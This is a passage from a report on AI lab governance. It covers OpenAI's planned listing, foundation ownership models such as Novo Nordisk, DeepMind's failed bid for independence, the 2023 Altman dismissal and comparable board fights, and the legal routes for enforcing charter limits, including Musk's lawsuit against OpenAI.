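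### What a stock market listing could change

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). In September, Altman said the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December, it expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion before then, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

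New investors could not vote away the Foundation's Class N rights without its consent. The risk is that the Foundation's board agrees to change those rights because banks or investors say the listing will go better without them. Directors who sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards would be under pressure from both sides. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after a listing.

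The safety committee's right to approve decisions has weaker protection. It comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which the two can ordinarily change by agreement, and nearly the same people direct both. The attorneys general would learn of a material change and could argue in court that it betrayed the charity's purpose. OpenAI has not published the contract, so public shareholders cannot use it to judge the risk.

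### Danish foundations as owners

Few American foundations control big companies, partly because tax law generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from holding more than 20 percent of a business's voting stock. The OpenAI Foundation avoids that limit because it still counts as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* Denmark has no such limit, and foundations there control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Typically, a founder gives the foundation a controlling stake and cannot take it back. The foundation's board then votes the shares and spends the dividends on research, the arts or other causes.

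*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) reports that these "industrial foundations" keep companies for longer than other owners do. Foundation-owned companies also borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an AI lab's owner to be patient. They don't show that foundation ownership caused the difference, since founders may have been more willing to give foundations companies that were already stable. Replacing managers less often can also mean that an owner is lazy. But if foundations were generally lazy, their companies should make less money, and Thomsen's earlier work found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others.

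Thomsen and the law professor Henry Hansmann looked for an explanation in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), which covers 113 Danish companies owned by foundations between 2003 and 2008. They measured how separate each foundation was from its company, including how far the two boards overlapped, and found that companies performed better when the two were more separate. They suggest that a separate foundation board judges the company by its results, as an owner would, while a board full of the company's own people ends up defending decisions it helped to make.

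This is limited evidence against OpenAI's argument for shared directors. The study measured financial performance, not safety, and the causation could be reversed if foundations put their own directors on a company's board when it gets into trouble.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation did that in 2025. Through a holding company, it owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's stock and about 77 percent of the votes. Novo Nordisk had become Europe's most valuable company by selling the weight-loss drug Wegovy and the diabetes drug Ozempic, but then lost market share to its American competitor Eli Lilly. Its share price fell by more than half from its 2024 peak, and the company replaced its chief executive.

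The Foundation also wanted to replace much of the board. The company's chair, Helge Lund, proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. On October 21, the two sides announced that they could not agree, and that Lund and the six other independent directors would leave. On November 14, shareholders elected a new board chaired by Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016 and already chaired the Foundation.

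The vote came 24 days after the announcement, and the Foundation could not lose because it held 77 percent of the votes. Foundation owners can therefore act quickly and against the wishes of a company's directors. Sørensen's explanation was that the old board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market.

But the same person now chaired the company and its controlling shareholder. If Sørensen's plan for Novo Nordisk went badly, the power to remove him would lie with the Foundation's directors, whose board he chairs. Denmark's voluntary code for such foundations advises directors not to sit on the boards of companies the foundation only partly owns. Sørensen still needs a majority on each board, so he does not have the one-person control that Musk has at SpaceX. But the seven people who had just disagreed with him were no longer on Novo Nordisk's board.

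The Foundation also had a commercial reason to act. Sales growth was slowing, the share price had collapsed, and the Foundation's own wealth depended on both. A foundation that owned an AI lab would face a different test if the lab were making record profits from a model its safety staff considered dangerous. The Danish record contains little evidence about how a foundation would behave in that situation.

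### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders wanted something like a nonprofit parent but never got one. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold the London lab to Google in 2014 for about £400 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Google never published the names of the board's members.

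From about 2015, DeepMind's leaders tried to negotiate a more independent structure. According to Parmy Olson's 2021 account in The Wall Street Journal, they wanted a legal form like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, they told employees about a plan to separate from Google.

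The talks went on for years, and Google funded DeepMind's research throughout. In April 2021, Hassabis told the staff that the talks had ended without an agreement. A review council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

Google may have negotiated in good faith for much of that time, but it didn't have to give anything up because it owned all of DeepMind's stock and could choose its directors. The founders had some practical control because Google needed them and their researchers. To use it, however, they would have had to threaten to leave, and leaving meant abandoning the models and computers to Google. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a much stronger position in 2025 because it already owned the rights the company wanted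 to change, and two attorneys general could go to court to protect them.

DeepMind's founders had the most leverage in the weeks before they sold the lab to Google. They could have asked for a golden share with a veto over military work, or a trust with the right to appoint some of the lab's directors, and written either one into the sale contract and DeepMind's charter. Google might have offered less money or withdrawn, but after the sale only Google could grant such rights.

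## What happened when boards tried to remove a powerful chief executive

OpenAI's nonprofit already had the kind of legal rights that DeepMind's founders could not get from Google. In November 2023, its board used the strongest of these, the right to dismiss the chief executive, to remove Sam Altman. Five days later he was back in the job, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

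### The board's power and its stated reason

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose their own successors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive of the whole organization. Altman was a director and had one vote.

Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which cut the board from nine members to six: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Dismissing Altman therefore took four votes instead of five. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but had waited because it did not seem feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

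On November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The next day, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman, and he quit the company that day.

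### The evidence against Altman

Testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, suggests that the directors were mainly concerned about Altman's honesty and management. Early reports had often described a clash between people who wanted to sell AI products quickly and people who worried about safety.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the board's discussions.

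Murati supplied most of the screenshots in the memo and some of its most damaging claims. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, without checking it with the colleague who had told her. The memo named several people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever hadn't talked to them and didn't know whether anyone else had. He testified that it hadn't occurred to him to talk to them, and said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is in such matters.

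Murati stood by her criticisms at the trial. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). The memo covered what seems to be the same episode, though Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Safety was part of the case against Altman, mostly because colleagues thought he had misled them about it.

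Altman had no chance to answer any of this before the board dismissed him. Toner's own seat was also in dispute. In October 2023, she had published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes Altman's later apology, in which he said he should have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care". Because Toner voted to dismiss Altman soon after he had discussed removing her, his supporters had a reason to doubt her motives, though this doesn't make the complaints about him false.

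The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the previous board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner and McCauley said in reply that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

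### The five days

Murati did not defend the dismissal, although she had supplied much of the evidence for it and was the board's first choice as successor. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Murati would stay as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner said Murati showed no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would influence the outcome.

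OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that allowing this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her position was defensible in principle, because a charity set up to benefit humanity has no absolute duty to keep a particular company alive. But it was a terrible thing to say to people whose jobs and savings depended on that company. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case.

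That weekend, the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He opposed the merger, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger would have given the board an experienced replacement for Altman, but it would also have put two of the leading AI labs under the same management.

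On Sunday, November 19, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who used to run the video streaming site Twitch. By then she was helping Altman try to return. The two exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours. In one, Murati said the directors didn't care if everyone quit, as long as Altman didn't have his "hand on agi". Altman wrote that he was willing to walk away if that would help.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone at OpenAI. Staff sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Murati signed first. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from a staff of 700 that day, while Field gives a later total of more than 750. OpenAI had about 770 employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026),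 a Chinese news report, so about 97 percent of them may have signed.

Sutskever signed too. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, Hetzner and Ivanova reported that day in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). At the trial, he testified that the company would have been destroyed "had I not done this", according to CTech. He said under oath that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman leaving, although a newspaper article had claimed he expected them to cheer.

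With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. Nobody had the legal power to remove them.

### What the staff and Microsoft could take away

Many OpenAI employees were about to sell some of their shares when Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some outside investors considered valuing their stakes at zero, and employees could reasonably fear that their own shares would be worth nothing if Altman stayed away. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that the sale went through in February 2024, after his return, at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for about $2.8 million.

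Money probably mattered, but we can't tell from the letter how much. Some signers were loyal to Altman, and others may have been angry that the board would not explain itself. Signing was also fairly safe once Microsoft had promised everyone a job, and it got safer with each new name. Nobody knows how many would have left. The directors had to decide whether to test the threat, and if they guessed wrong, they would have been in charge of a company with almost no staff.

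Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it supplied the computers. Altman had said earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, and much of Microsoft's investment was believed to be credits for using them. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff also removed the main drawback of leaving, since researchers could expect to keep working together under Altman with plenty of computing power.

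Microsoft also wanted the crisis to end, because its share price had fallen on news of the dismissal. Nadella testified that the board's handling of the matter was "amateur city" and that he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to be candid about, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever stands by his role in Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2026).

### The settlement

Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, would chair a new board whose other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats.

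Altman's side still needed the old directors to agree, since only they could appoint new ones, so the old directors won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, there would be an investigation, and neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat. But in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, the new board gave Altman his seat back and added three more directors.

Jesse Fried, the law professor who uses Ben & Jerry's as a warning about mission guardians, thinks OpenAI's directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". He told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that Altman is still in charge, while the directors who cared about safety and several leading safety researchers have left. His paper with Idan Reiter adds that Murati and Sutskever later each founded an AI company without a mission guardian.

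Fried is right about the outcome for the directors. But their failure doesn't show whether they were wrong about Altman, or whether a better-prepared board would also have lost. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to restore order. She knew the staff well, though she was also defending her own decision to switch sides.

Several other witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion when he testified at the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. In 2017, he helped write the email warning Musk about an "AGI dictatorship". Eight years later, he testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians".

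### Uber

Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, was in a stronger formal position than Altman. He had shares with ten votes each and, since 2016, the right to fill three extra board seats. But he did not have a majority of the votes, because early investors also had ten-vote shares. According to a lawsuit that the venture capital firm Benchmark later filed against him, he held about 16 percent of the votes and Benchmark held about 20 percent. Kalanick relied on the extra seats and on allies among the other early shareholders.

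In February 2017, Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its culture. In June, the board adopted Holder's recommendations and Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, went on leave. A week later, two Benchmark partners met him at a Chicago hotel with a letter in which five investors, who together held about 40 percent of the votes, called on him to resign immediately.

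Kalanick could have refused, since 40 percent is not a majority and the board had not voted to dismiss him. Uber still had billions of dollars in the bank, but it was losing money quickly and expected to need investors again for new funding and a stock market listing. A public fight with its biggest backers would have made both harder, and Kalanick resigned within hours.

Kalanick stayed on the board, and in September he filled two of his three extra seats without consulting the other directors. Within days, the board, including Kalanick, voted unanimously to abolish the ten-vote shares and add more seats, on condition that the Japanese investor SoftBank bought a large stake. When the deal closed in January 2018, Kalanick sold nearly a third of his stock for about $1.4 billion.

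### WeWork

Adam Neumann, a co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, held a majority of the shareholder votes. His supervoting shares carried 20 votes each, so he could have replaced any director who opposed him.

WeWork had lost $1.6 billion in 2018 and was relying on a stock market listing to raise at least $3 billion and unlock a $6 billion bank loan. When it published its prospectus in August 2019, investors objected to the losses, to the company's business dealings with its chief executive, Adam Neumann, and to a clause that gave his wife a role in choosing his successor. Neumann dropped the clause and cut his votes to ten a share, but this did not satisfy investors. SoftBank had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January, and by September WeWork's bankers were discussing less than $15 billion. The company postponed the listing.

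WeWork could have run out of cash within months, and SoftBank was the most likely source of more. On September 24, Neumann and the rest of the board voted for him to step down as chief executive. He also cut his votes to three per share, which ended his majority. SoftBank agreed to rescue the company in October, and Neumann left the board. The deal offered him a $185 million consulting fee and the chance to sell up to about $970 million of stock, although SoftBank later disputed parts of it.

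If Neumann had used his votes to replace the directors, he would have controlled a company that could not pay its bills. His votes still gave him something to sell, which probably helps explain why SoftBank offered him so much when his company was nearly out of money.

### CBS

In 2018, the directors of the broadcaster CBS targeted its controlling shareholder rather than its chief executive. Shari Redstone ran National Amusements, her family's holding company, which had about 80 percent of CBS's votes but about 10 percent of its stock. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which her family also controlled, but CBS's chief executive, Leslie Moonves, and most of the directors did not.

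The directors planned to give every shareholder new voting shares as a dividend, which would have cut National Amusements from 80 percent of the votes to about 17 percent. They expected Redstone to replace them before they could vote on the dividend, so on May 14 they asked a Delaware court to restrain her until they had met.

On May 16, the day of the hearing, National Amusements changed CBS's bylaws so that such a dividend needed the support of 90 percent of the directors. The next day, the judge, Andre Bouchard, declined to restrain Redstone. He thought the directors had a claim worth hearing, but that a controlling shareholder is normally entitled to protect its control and that the court could undo any wrongful act later. The directors approved the dividend anyway, on condition that a court found it valid, but their vote of eleven to three was 79 percent, short of the 90 percent the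 new bylaw required.

The two sides settled in September, when Moonves resigned over allegations of sexual misconduct. CBS cancelled the dividend and replaced six of its directors. National Amusements promised that for two years it would not propose a merger between CBS and Viacom, but the new board took up the idea itself, and the companies merged in December 2019.

### Votes and practical control

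| Case | Who held the formal votes | What the other side could withhold | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Four of the six nonprofit directors | Staff labor and Microsoft's computing power | Altman, without a board seat at first |
| Uber, 2017 | No one alone: Kalanick had about 16%, five investors about 40% | Future funding and public support | The investors |
| WeWork, 2019 | Neumann, with a majority | Cash the company needed within months | SoftBank and the other directors |
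| CBS, 2018 | Redstone's family company, with about 80% | Very little | Redstone |

Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive days after the board fired him, although he didn't have voting control. Adam Neumann had voting control of WeWork but still stepped down as chief executive under pressure. Voting control is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to keep control of a company. Travis Kalanick's removal at Uber is weaker evidence for this, because the investors who forced him out had more votes than he did.

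The outcome seems to have depended heavily on how soon the company would run short of money or staff. WeWork needed cash within months, and OpenAI could have lost its staff within days. CBS was profitable and needed nothing urgently from the directors who opposed Redstone, so she could wait for the courts and use her votes. At an AI lab, a founder with a large voting majority and plenty of money would be closer to Redstone's position than to Neumann's. SpaceX raised so much when it went public that it would be hard to pressure Musk by withholding funds.

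Four cases can show what is possible, but not how often it happens. These four are also famous because someone fought openly. If a founder has enough votes, directors and investors may never attempt a removal, as seems to be the case at Meta, so there is no fight to report. The sample therefore probably makes voting control look weaker than it is. It also leaves out the many boards that dismiss a chief executive without much trouble.

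The people with practical control also weren't defending the public in any of these cases. Uber's investors were protecting a very valuable investment, and OpenAI's staff had money and loyalty at stake. Such leverage could protect a bad chief executive from a responsible board as well as a good one from a reckless board. Staff may also lose leverage as AI does more of their work.

### What might have changed the result in 2023

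OpenAI's board most obviously lacked a committed successor. The directors named Murati without making sure that she would defend the decision, lost her support within two days and then turned to an outsider. If she had told the staff on Friday that she had raised many of the concerns herself, some employees would probably have waited to hear more. She might have refused if the directors had asked her in advance, but then they would have known not to rely on her.

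OpenAI's directors also needed reasons they could show to other people. A memo consisting mostly of one executive's screenshots was enough to start an inquiry, but it was weak grounds for dismissing a popular chief executive. WilmerHale's later review took three months and included interviews with dozens of people. The directors could have commissioned a similar review before they acted and put Altman on leave in the meantime. At Uber, Holder's investigation was public and Kalanick was already on leave when the investors moved against him, so his departure was less of a shock.

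An inquiry takes time and is hard to keep secret. Sutskever thought Altman would stop the discussions if he found out about them, and Altman had enough support among the staff to make that plausible. An inquiry might also have concluded, as WilmerHale did, that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The board might then have kept him on under stricter terms, which would have been a better result for the directors than losing their seats.

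Independent lawyers might have helped with both the inquiry and its aftermath. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner said that a company lawyer tried to pressure her during the crisis with what she saw as an intimidation tactic. A company's lawyers work with its managers every day, so directors who are about to dismiss the chief executive need a lawyer who answers only to them and can tell them whether a threat like that has any legal basis.

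The directors could easily have briefed Nadella and the senior staff within an hour of the announcement, with two or three specific examples of what Altman had done. Legal risk may have discouraged them, since Altman could have sued over a false accusation. But they also had little reason to prepare a briefing because, according to WilmerHale, they had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

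Funding was the hardest problem to fix in a few weeks. The board could have asked the buyers in the share sale to commit to a price regardless of who was chief executive, but they might well have refused, because Altman was part of what they were paying for. When Microsoft first invested, OpenAI could also have asked it to promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff in large numbers. Antitrust law limits such promises, and California law generally stops employers from barring staff from joining a competitor. A second supplier of computing power would have been safer than either promise, though OpenAI would still have needed people to run the models.

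A committed successor and a proper explanation seem the most likely of these preparations to have changed the result, because the staff letter's force depended on almost everyone signing. If a third of the employees had not signed, Microsoft could still have hired the rest, but the directors would have had a company left to run.

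## Who can enforce the rules in court

If a founder ignores a charter's limits, someone has to go to court to enforce them. The plaintiff needs standing (the legal right to bring the case) and a reason to spend years and a lot of money on it.

Suppose Moss, the retired founder of the fictional lab Larkfield, returns as chief executive and appoints four friends to board seats that only the foundation's trustees can fill under the charter. Any shareholder or director could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, to decide who is validly on the board. Such cases move quickly, and the charter would settle this one. If the rightful directors instead ignored warnings about a dangerous model, the charter probably wouldn't clearly settle the dispute, and the people with the best reason to complain might have no right to sue.

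| Possible plaintiff | What they can usually sue over | Why they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Harm to themselves or to the company | The decision may have made them money |
| Directors | Who validly sits on the board, or the company's own claims if most directors agree | The majority may have made the decision |
| Attorneys general | Misuse of a charity's assets, or breaches of other state laws | They have many other cases and may face an election |
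| Donors to a charity | Breach of conditions attached to their gifts | Most gifts have no conditions |
| The public | Their own injuries | The injury has to come first |

### What a benefit corporation's directors owe

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the people affected cannot enforce that duty. If a lab's model attacked a town's water supply, the town could perhaps sue the company for its losses, but it could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance.

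Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the stock can sue over the balance. At a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. OpenAI is unlisted and was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to OPB, so its shareholders would need about $17 billion of stock to sue. If OpenAI goes public, they will need $2 million.

Shareholders who meet the threshold will still find it hard to win. The law protects a director's decision that was informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict of interest.

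The Court of Chancery applied this protection in July 2026. MPower Financing, a benefit corporation, was short of cash and took money from two lenders, whose share of its common stock could rise from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). Other shareholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders, but the judge held that a benefit corporation's directors don't have to. He dismissed the case because the plaintiffs conceded that the directors who approved the deal were independent, and complained only about the search for a better price.

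The ruling helps a board that wants to turn down a lucrative bid to protect its mission. It would equally protect directors who carefully considered the mission and still accepted the bid. Benefit status therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires them to.

### How xAI dropped its status

A company can also stop being a benefit corporation. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the outstanding shares to approve this, but Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reports that the state lowered the requirement to a simple majority. The board still has to propose the change before shareholders vote, so a founder with 51 percent of the votes and a friendly board could make it without anyone else's approval. At Anthropic, the four directors whom the Trust elects could refuse to propose it, and OpenAI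 needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission.

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* later reported from state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own public purpose.

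The change attracted so little attention that Fortune (2025) still named xAI among the AI companies that had chosen this structure a year later. No shareholder is known to have sued. Musk's investors had little reason to sue, since they had backed a company he ran and the change removed an obligation that could only have cost them money.

### When a founder is on both sides of a deal

Delaware law is stricter about self-dealing. Suppose a founder controls a lab and owns a chip company, and the lab buys the chip company for $10 billion. If another shareholder sues, courts traditionally apply the "entire fairness" test, which requires the founder to prove that both the process and the price were fair. If the chip company was worth only $7 billion, the founder could owe the lab $3 billion.

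For about a decade, a company could reliably avoid that test only by getting two approvals, one from a committee of independent directors and one from a majority of the votes held by other shareholders. The deal had to be made conditional on both approvals before the two sides started bargaining over price.

These rules restrain founders who want to take money out of a company. They don't cover a founder who orders the release of an unsafe model, because the founder isn't making a deal with the company. Delaware judges are also reluctant to stop controllers from defending their voting power, and one refused to do so in 2018 when the directors of CBS asked.

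### Musk's pay at Tesla

Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's pay in 2018. Earlier that year, Tesla had granted Musk stock options that would be worth up to about $56 billion if the company met a series of targets for market value and business results. Most of the other shareholders' votes had been in favor of the grant. Tesla later met the targets.

In January 2024, after a trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick cancelled the whole award. Musk held only 21.9 percent of the stock, but she found that he had controlled Tesla in this deal through his power as its star chief executive and his ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him. The shareholders' earlier approval did not make the award valid because Tesla had not told them about those ties. That June, Tesla gave shareholders the judge's findings and held another vote, and they approved the award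 again. McCormick ruled that a new vote could not reverse the outcome of a trial.

In the final appeal, decided on December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award, by then worth well over $100 billion. It held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because it left him unpaid for six years of work. The court didn't clear him of breaching his duties, and it granted Tesla's side $1 in damages. It also cut the fee for Tornetta's lawyers from $345 million to roughly $54 million.

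In this case, a very small shareholder made the world's richest man testify under oath, and the lawsuit deprived him of the options for almost two years. But it took seven and a half years, Musk ran Tesla throughout, and he ended up keeping all the options. Lawyers usually pay for such cases themselves and collect only if they win, so the reduced fee, though still large, makes similar cases less attractive to them.

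### Changing the law, or leaving it

By the end of 2024, Tesla, SpaceX and The Trade Desk had moved their incorporation out of Delaware. In March 2025, Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which made its corporate law friendlier to founders. The state's Supreme Court has since upheld it.

Greco and Guarnera explain that a deal with a controlling shareholder is now generally safe if either a committee of disinterested directors or a vote of disinterested shareholders approves it in good faith and without gross negligence. Only a deal to take the company private needs both approvals. In the chip example, the founder could skip the shareholder vote by persuading a committee of directors the founder had elected, as long as those directors had no significant stake in the deal or tie to the founder.

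The amendment also requires someone without a majority to hold at least a third of the votes to count as a controlling shareholder. Musk, with 21.9 percent of Tesla, would not have qualified. The same amendment limits the documents that shareholders can demand before they sue, mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Greco and Guarnera advise benefit corporations to show in those records that directors considered every interest they had to balance, so a suspicious shareholder will mostly see papers that lawyers prepared with a lawsuit in mind.

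Since May 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3 percent of the stock before they can sue on the company's behalf. Tesla, which had reincorporated in Texas in 2024, adopted the full 3 percent almost immediately. Its shareholders now need about 100 million shares to bring such a suit, whereas Richard Tornetta held only nine when he sued over Elon Musk's pay package. Nevada has no such threshold, but its directors and officers are generally liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. Shareholders there would have little chance of holding a board liable for carelessness about a dangerous model.

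A founder's own votes normally count toward approving a company's legal move to another state. When Tripadvisor, a travel company with a controlling shareholder, planned to move to Nevada, minority shareholders sued to stop it. In February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them because the company was not trying to escape any existing or threatened claim. A founder may therefore have to justify moving a company that is already facing a lawsuit, but can avoid this by moving it before any claim is made or threatened.

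Reincorporating in another state is easier at SpaceX, where Musk has enough votes to choose the board, than at Anthropic. A Delaware company's board has to propose the move, so the Trust's four directors at Anthropic could prevent it.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court as a donor. He said he had given money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He argued that this condition created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for a particular purpose, and that the defendants broke it and enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

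OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in a January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. California's Supreme Court had decided in 1964 that people with a special interest in a charity could sue alongside the attorney general, partly because leaving all enforcement to one office was impractical. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a trust has such an interest, even if the donor, like Musk, gave through funds that legally owned the money before passing it on.

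Some of the evidence embarrassed OpenAI. After Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes in November 2017 that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". But Altman had sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk had replied to neither. In 2020, Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He said he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023.

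Musk wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they answered only the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day.

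Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026)). He may struggle to win it, because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on questions of fact, such as when he knew enough to sue. The judge said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune (2026).

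If the verdict stands, Musk can't use this case to undo OpenAI's restructuring. The verdict does not settle whether his gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether Microsoft helped. A win for Musk would have settled those questions, but it wouldn't have shown whether the Foundation can control OpenAI today. That depends on the Foundation's stock and overlapping board, which the jury did not have to consider.

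The ruling on standing may help other donors more than the verdict discourages them, though a trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts. Few donors could pay for a case like this, and Musk, who could, owned a competitor and had once wanted control of OpenAI himself. OpenAI also argued that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him, but the jury didn't reach that defense, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their rules.

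### Attorneys general and the Hershey sale

People who are neither donors nor shareholders can ask an attorney general to act for them. Former OpenAI employees and several charities did this before the 2025 restructuring, according to Fortune, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms that no private plaintiff had won. An attorney general can sue without owning stock, can demand documents, and has public money to pay for a case.

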